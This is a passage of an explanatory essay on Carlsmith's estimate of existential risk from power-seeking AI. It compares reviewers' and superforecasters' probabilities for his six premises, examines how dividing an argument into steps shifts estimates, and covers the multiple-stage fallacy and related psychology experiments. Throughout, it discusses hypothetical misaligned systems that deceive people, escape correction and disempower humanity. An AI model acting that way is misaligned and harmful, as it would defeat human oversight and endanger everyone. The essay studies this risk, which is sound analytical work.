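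Carlsmith repeated his comparison with chimpanzees and imagined a world of powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems are evenly matched, so none takes over, but no human institution can compete with any of them. He also noted that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a rogue system could be dangerous without controlling much of the world's supply.

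These replies show that competition among AI systems isn't enough to protect people, but not that people would be uncompetitive. Carlsmith agrees that much of the disagreement is about whether they would be. Aschenbrenner expects narrow AI tools, such as programs that defend against hacking, to keep people competitive, but Carlsmith suspects that systems that plan will outdo them. The comparison with China has the same weakness as Svarc's comparison with states, since a government needs people and an advanced AI system might not.

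Aschenbrenner also found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way and deceive people together. American and Chinese military systems, for instance, would have to cooperate instead of fighting each other. Carlsmith answered that they could all be misaligned without coordinating, because nobody had learned how to build aligned ones. This explains why they might all fail, but misaligned rivals could still expose or obstruct one another. Carlsmith thinks that would help only for a while.

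The software engineer was more doubtful one step earlier, giving high-impact failures only 10 percent but disempowerment 90 percent. The engineer expected small failures to teach developers how to avoid large ones, and rejected Carlsmith's comparison with climate change because far fewer organisations will be able to build APS systems than can emit greenhouse gases. Multiplying the two scores gives 9 percent for the engineer and 13 percent for Aschenbrenner. They roughly agree on how likely people are to lose control from this point on, but disagree on whether people will stop the process before or after it causes a trillion dollars of damage.

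Soares has little faith in either kind of correction. He thinks few systems will be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale may never come. If one did come, he expects people would fail to act on it. He called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would not even end the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Kokotajlo gave high scores for similar reasons. He also doubted that suitable warnings would come or that civilisation would respond well.

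Carlsmith found the coronavirus example fairly compelling. But he thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people and could be stopped only by shutting down the internet, the result would be research bans and perhaps threats of war against anyone who built another. Soares agreed that something so dramatic might work, but he didn't expect it to happen. Carlsmith also said he was considering raising his 40 percent estimate for disempowerment, because enormous damage and complete disempowerment probably coincide more often than that figure implied. Such a change would help explain why his overall estimate later rose above 10 percent.

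Most reviewers gave the catastrophe premise a high probability, and those who didn't mainly disagreed about values. Aschenbrenner gave it 50 percent because he thought systems that escaped correction would probably be only subtly misaligned, and might even have better values than ours. Tarsney thought it plausible that, in some of these scenarios, people had been wrong to refuse the systems power.

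### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, answered nearly the same survey on their own. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and others could join. It reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

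| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought Carlsmith's first three premises were more likely to all be true than he did, with final medians that multiply to about 42 percent, twice his 21 percent. They thought the last three were much less likely to follow, with medians that multiply to 0.5 percent, against his 25 percent. These products are only a guide, because a group's medians need not multiply to its median overall estimate. Disempowerment accounts for most of the difference on the last three premises. Their median for it is an eighth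 of his, while their medians for high-impact failures and catastrophe are each about two-fifths of his.

In the individual answers from September 2022, disempowerment was also the lowest or joint lowest score for 13 of the 21 superforecasters, counting one who wrote only "less than .5%". None of them rated incentives lowest. The first group of reviewers had spread their lowest scores over the whole list of premises, and only two clearly rated disempowerment lowest. The superforecasters hadn't yet discussed the questions with one another, so group discussion can't explain why so many doubted the same premise.

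The forecasters still disagreed enormously, which their medians don't show. For high-impact failures, one gave a probability of 0.001 percent and another gave 100 percent. For disempowerment, the answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

Carlsmith says he lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The written reviews he had read had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone, since superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. He was especially reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics.

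He accepts that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, consistency required him to lower it somewhat when theirs came in lower. But he thinks he would have expected lower numbers, so he learned less from them. Suppose his estimate was 10 percent, he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the superforecasters would come in lower, and higher numbers would have moved him to 14 percent. Then lower numbers should move him to 9 percent, because 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.

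This justifies a small change, but Carlsmith's point about written arguments is weaker than it looks. He himself suggests that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging how much weight each consideration deserves, and that this judgment is hard to put into an argument. If so, a reviewer's estimate could be informative even if the review contained nothing new to him.

### Different questions under the same headings

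Some of the disagreement may be about wording. Garfinkel said he found it hard to give the central claim a probability because he wasn't sure what would count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He thought one could argue either way about whether the term covers the economist Robin Hanson's scenario, in which emulated human brains do nearly all the work and hold nearly all the power. Carlsmith replied that it would depend on whether the emulations were human and on how deliberately people had brought that world about.

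One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, one for each of two meanings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. Another put catastrophe at 10 percent given all the earlier premises, but put the probability of all six premises being true at 15 percent, which is impossible if the forecaster answered both questions as written. Soares said he was using his own idea of a dangerous system, roughly one that can think long and deeply enough to find something like a lethal nanotechnology, so his scores for the later premises are partly about more powerful machines than the ones Carlsmith defined.

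Estimates for the first premise depend heavily on definitions. The superforecasters who gave APS systems an 80 percent chance by 2070 gave artificial general intelligence only 40 percent by the same year. Carlsmith says the two figures are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he questions whether they differ enough to justify so large a gap. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13 percent chance in a survey after a separate contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. That survey required AI cheap enough to substitute fully for human labour, or a comparable transformation.

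Neither panel is a random sample of experts. Carlsmith's employer commissioned both, and several of the first reviewers already worked on AI risk. The estimates are also old. Aschenbrenner dated his views to July 2021, and the final superforecasts are from May 2023. Nobody appears to have published newer estimates for the same six premises. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, based on a survey from April and May 2026, covers when advanced AI will arrive and how it will affect American life, so it is mainly relevant to premise 1.

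New evidence about whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would change some of the old estimates much more than others. Wallace and the software engineer both put the overall risk at 2 percent. If Wallace became certain that APS systems would be feasible by then and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise to about 17 percent, more than twice what Carlsmith's would be after the same change. The engineer's estimate would rise to 2.5 percent.

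## How the number and form of the steps change which one looks weakest

The reviewers and superforecasters all scored the same list of premises, so their answers differed because they held different views and understood the wording differently. Carlsmith also scored several versions of his own argument. His views are meant to be the same in each, so if a different premise looks weakest, the cause is probably how he divided the argument.

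The three-premise version in his appendix leaves out the premise about strong incentives and combines the last three premises of the longer list into the single claim that deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

One way to compare the two lists is to measure how much each premise lowers the overall probability. Because that probability is a product, taking logarithms turns it into a sum, to which each premise contributes −ln p, where p is its credence and ln is the natural logarithm. A certain premise contributes 0, one at 50 percent contributes 0.69, and one at 25 percent contributes 1.39. Dividing each contribution by the sum gives that premise's share of the doubt.

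| Premise | Credence | −ln p | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six premises** | | | |
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 0.43 | 15% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 0.22 | 8% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.92 | 31% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.43 | 15% |
| 5. Nearly all humans disempowered | 40% | 0.92 | 31% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.05 | 2% |
| **Three premises** | | | |
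| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 0.43 | 14% |
| 2. Alignment much harder | 35% | 1.05 | 34% |
| 3. Catastrophic disempowerment | 20% | 1.61 | 52% |

The products are 5.1 and 4.6 percent, and Carlsmith rounds both to 5. (Strictly, the shorter list should give the higher total, because it also covers catastrophes that happen without strong incentives, but the difference is small enough to be rounding.)

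Alignment difficulty and disempowerment tie for the lowest credence on the longer list, while the last premise is lowest on the shorter one and accounts for more than half of the doubt. Carlsmith's original credences for the last three premises multiply to 25 percent, so combining them into one premise would have given it the lowest credence on the list even if he had not changed any of them.

Other ways of combining the same six credences make other premises look weakest.

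| How the six premises are combined | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2–3, then 4–6 | 65% | 32% | **25%** |
| 1–2, then 3–4, then 5–6 | 52% | **26%** | 38% |
| 1–3, then 4, then 5–6 | **21%** | 65% | 38% |

Splitting a premise has the opposite effect. Someone could divide disempowerment into the claim that AI systems will gain enough power to control humanity and the claim that people will fail to take it back. If each claim gets 63 percent, the two still multiply to about 40 percent, but alignment difficulty is now the only premise as low as 40. Shares are easier to compare across lists than credences, because a combined premise's share is the sum of its parts' shares.

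Some premises still look weakest when the list is divided differently. The superforecasters' final median for disempowerment was 5 percent. Splitting that premise into two equally likely steps gives 22 percent each, still lower than their median for any other premise. Combining the four earlier premises into one gives 10 percent, twice the figure for disempowerment. So the superforecasters' doubt about disempowerment is much less sensitive to how the steps are divided than Carlsmith's is.

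### Dropping the conditions

Carlsmith puts the probability of disempowerment at 40 percent if the first four premises are true, and the probability that all of the first five are true is only 5.4 percent. The two figures are consistent, but a reader who sees "AI systems will disempower humanity" listed at 5 percent may conclude that Carlsmith finds this step especially hard to believe, when most of the doubt comes from the earlier steps.

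If every premise loses its conditions in this way, the figures become running products, which fall from 65 percent for the first premise to 5.1 percent for the last. (The later figures could be slightly higher, since AI might disempower people by a route that skips some of the premises.) The premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith doubts least, now has the lowest figure because it comes last. Multiplying these six figures together would give about 0.003 percent, almost 2,000 times too low.

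The order of the premises can change which one looks weakest, even when each probability is still conditional on the earlier premises. Maria's neighbour gave snow a probability of 0.5 and school closure 0.8 if it snowed. If the school closes only when it snows, the neighbour could instead start with closure, at 0.4, and then give snow a probability of 1 given closure. The combined probability is 0.4 either way, but snow looks weaker in the first order and closure in the second. Carlsmith's premises follow the order in which the events would happen. This makes the conditions easier to imagine, but it also means that the early premises include doubts that would otherwise appear in later ones.

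### The multiple-stage fallacy

The effects described so far would occur even if the judge were perfectly consistent, but the multiple-stage fallacy mainly involves inconsistent judgments. Yudkowsky coined the term for making an event look too improbable by dividing it into many steps and multiplying their estimated probabilities. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's account, which lists three errors. People don't fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they judge the later ones. They overlook ways the event could happen without all the steps. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

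Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing opinion of Trump, rather than the one he would have had after seeing Trump win the early contests. Trump did win the nomination, but one surprising result can't show that the method was at fault.

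An invented example shows how much this kind of learning can matter. Suppose there are six steps and two equally likely kinds of world. Each step has a 90 percent chance in a dangerous world and a 10 percent chance in a safe one. The first step should get 50 percent. Each step that happens makes it more likely that the world is dangerous, so the second should get 82 percent, the third 89 percent, and the rest about 90 percent. The chance of all six is then 27 percent, but a judge who gave every step 50 percent would get 1.6 percent. The correct estimates also make the first step look weakest, although all six steps are equally likely within each kind of world.

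Carlsmith's credences don't rise like this. In his replies, printed with Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says that a fast takeoff or a generally incompetent civilisation might be a common cause linking the premises, and that he would like to look for others. But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and either when APS systems will arrive or how well people will respond. If he is right, learning that one of these went badly should not make the others much more likely to go badly.

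Kaufman was also defending his own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work, which Yudkowsky had criticised. He replies that he did assume the earlier steps had happened. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. But he concedes that it is hard to imagine having learned that several uncertain things had happened, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave him a 75 percent chance of failure.

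He still thinks that multiplying steps is usually a good method, because it makes people think a process through. He says businesses use it successfully to estimate how many potential customers will get through each stage and end up buying something. This example is less encouraging for AI forecasts, because a business can count how many people complete each stage, while nobody has a record of civilisations that built APS systems.

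Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. He notes that Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these figures, and worries that it mostly reflects the method.

Carlsmith's shorter list didn't give a noticeably higher total, though it should have if the number of steps had controlled his answer. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he wrote the shorter list after getting used to the longer one and tried to keep his figures consistent. Soares also tested himself by scoring both lists. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower total than three, and they did, at 69 percent instead of 77. The extra premise, strong incentives, can't explain the gap because he gave it 100 percent. He took the gap as a sign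 that he had partly committed the fallacy too. Timelines had his lowest credence on both lists, so the number of premises affected how worried he seemed but not which premise he doubted most.

Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, the probability that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and a forecaster who refuses to multiply will get it wrong. He thinks a good reconstruction shows as many separate requirements as the argument has, and makes any common cause a premise of its own. Using very few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide requirements. In his view, even the shortest version needs at least two steps, that advanced AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and three is close to the minimum.

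He also doubts that his six premises miss many other routes. For example, almost any story in which AI permanently disempowers humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage. He thinks the most likely omissions are cases where incentives are weak, or where alignment is easy and people fail anyway, but he doesn't think these make up more than half of the risk.

### Listing the steps to survival

Carlsmith's appendix also has versions in which the premises are reasons to expect safety. The six-premise version starts with the claim that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. Each later claim assumes that the ones before it are false. Carlsmith gives the six claims probabilities of 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 percent. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of them is true, and the probability of that is about 95 percent.

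On the reworded list, the lowest figure belongs to the claim that disempowerment would not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith was surest of the corresponding premise on the original list, so the smallest number marks the premise he doubted most on the original list but the one he doubted least on the reworded list. The total is the same because each figure is 100 percent minus the original one. He says he reworded the premises to address a different bias, the feeling that it is more responsible to be sceptical of any claim. Testing whether that feeling had affected the estimate would require different people to score each wording without seeing the other.

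Soares is not reassured by the positive version, because it still treats catastrophe as needing many steps and survival as needing only one. Someone who gave each of the six reasons for safety 50 percent would conclude that the chance of survival was 63 in 64. He thinks survival also needs several things to go right, and his example has three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. With invented probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Having enough time is the weakest step on this list because it is the condition for survival least likely to be met, whereas the weakest step on Carlsmith's list is the condition for catastrophe least likely to be met.

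Carlsmith found the example helpful, but noticed that it depends on the claim that people need all three things to survive. They might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If people have an even chance of surviving when at least one requirement is missing, their overall chance of survival rises from 22.5 to about 61 percent. The list therefore leaves out the premise that all three are necessary, which matters more than any of the three it includes.

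Lifland's objection is about what people picture when they read the premises. He says board game players often aim for a position from which they are fairly sure to win, and that people should similarly ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. An intermediate position might be one in which the main developers agree to slow down, safer AI systems monitor for dangerous ones, and researchers use the time to work on alignment.

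He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine a particular system and ask whether it would take over, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. If ten developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of deploying a system that went catastrophically wrong, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one did so. A reader picturing one typical developer might give the premise a much lower probability, and might consider anything above 90 percent overconfident even with hundreds of developers.

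Carlsmith agreed that people need to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that his report could have emphasised this more. But he thought asking about a good future in general would bring in too much, including the misuse of aligned AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and merely mediocre futures. Lifland answered that one can ask which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. That narrower question seems a useful check on Carlsmith's last three premises. It does not show that his figures are too low, because many developers could also produce many aligned systems that help stop a dangerous one.

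The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out the opposite error, in which listing many alternative routes to an event can make it look too likely. If someone lists ten mutually exclusive routes and overestimates the probability of each by 2 percentage points, the total will be 20 points too high. Replacing a list of requirements with a list of dangers therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

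### What the superforecasters' two totals show

In May 2023, the superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.2 percent, but their median for the whole argument was 1 percent. This fivefold gap may reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, in which listing the steps makes a risk seem smaller than it does when people consider it as a whole. It could also come from using medians, which can produce such a gap even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent.

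| | Premise A | Premise B, given A | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Forecaster 2 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Forecaster 3 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 4 percent, while the median for both together is 18 percent. In the superforecasters' original answers from September 2022, the product of the medians was higher than the median overall estimate, at 0.9 percent versus 0.3 percent. If the later gap is evidence that lists of steps make people too optimistic, the earlier one is equally good evidence that they make people too pessimistic.

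In the individual answers from 2022, 13 of the 21 forecasters gave an overall estimate about equal to the product of their own six credences. Three gave a higher figure, two of them much higher. One put the whole argument at 5 percent although their credences multiplied to 0.007 percent, and another put it at 15 percent although theirs multiplied to 0.4 percent. One forecaster gave a lower figure, 12 percent when the product was 16 percent. The other four gave ranges, left a blank or were otherwise hard to compare. A few people may have felt that multiplying gave too small a number, but most seem to have accepted the product, or simply to have calculated it and reported the result.

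Good Judgment's survey also asked forecasters whether the product of their step probabilities differed from the estimate they would have made directly. This is a better way to look for the bias than comparing medians, though having just worked through six steps may still influence what forecasters think their direct estimate would have been. Even a clear difference would not show which estimate was wrong.

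The superforecasters also answered a question that needs only two steps. They gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6 percent chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These medians multiply to 2.4 percent, more than their 1 percent for Carlsmith's argument. But the longer deadline and broader description of the catastrophe, rather than the number of steps, could explain the difference.

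### Experiments on splitting an event

Psychologists have found that the way an event is described affects how likely people think it is. Death from an unnatural cause, for example, seems more likely when the description mentions car accidents, homicide, suicide and fires. According to support theory, as *Time Unpacking Effect on Intertemporal Decision-Making* summarises it, people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself.

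*Medicine in words and numbers* reports a similar result for diagnoses. Participants read about patients and gave probabilities to a set of possible diagnoses. The probabilities should have added up to 100 percent but added up to more, and the excess was larger when researchers replaced the single option "other" with several specific ones. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a general pattern in which the excess grows with the number of possibilities people judge separately. The excess averages zero when there are only two possibilities and one of them must be true.

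These experiments tested lists of alternatives, any one of which would be enough to bring about the outcome. They suggest that a long list of ways AI could destroy humanity would make destruction seem more likely, and that a list of survival stories might do the same for survival. They didn't test lists like Carlsmith's, in which every step has to happen.

People may also react differently when they are given the probabilities. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* examines a tendency to judge an outcome less likely when its probability is presented as several small parts instead of one total. The effect was fairly large in the basic experiment, weak when participants saw a pie chart, and absent when they did a maths problem. This suggests that doing a calculation can correct some mistakes in combining probabilities, though not errors in the separate estimates that go into it.

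The best-known research on how people judge the chance of several events all happening gives some support to Carlsmith's warning about short arguments. People often rate two events happening together as more likely than one of them happening at all, which is impossible. In an experiment that *The Bayesian Sampler* describes, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", and how many had "n" as their sixth letter. They gave the higher number for "ing" because those words are easier to think of, even though every one of them also has "n" as its sixth letter.

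Costello and Watts (2017) report that this mistake is much more common with some combinations of events than others. In one study, people made it up to 85 percent of the time when one event was unlikely and the other likely, but as little as 10 percent when both were unlikely. Some psychologists think it is often not a mistake, as the title of *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* indicates. If it is a mistake, a vivid story of an AI takeover could seem more probable than some of the steps it requires, and a direct estimate of the whole story would be too high. Listing the steps would then help correct the estimate, even if people chose probabilities too close to the middle.

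None of these experiments used an argument about AI. A direct test would randomly assign people to see Carlsmith's six premises, his three premises, or only the conclusion. Researchers could combine the six credences from each person in the first group into three steps and compare the results with the credences of people who saw only three premises. Any change from combining the credences would be arithmetic, and any remaining difference between these groups would be due to how people respond to the list, apart from chance and the slightly different wording.
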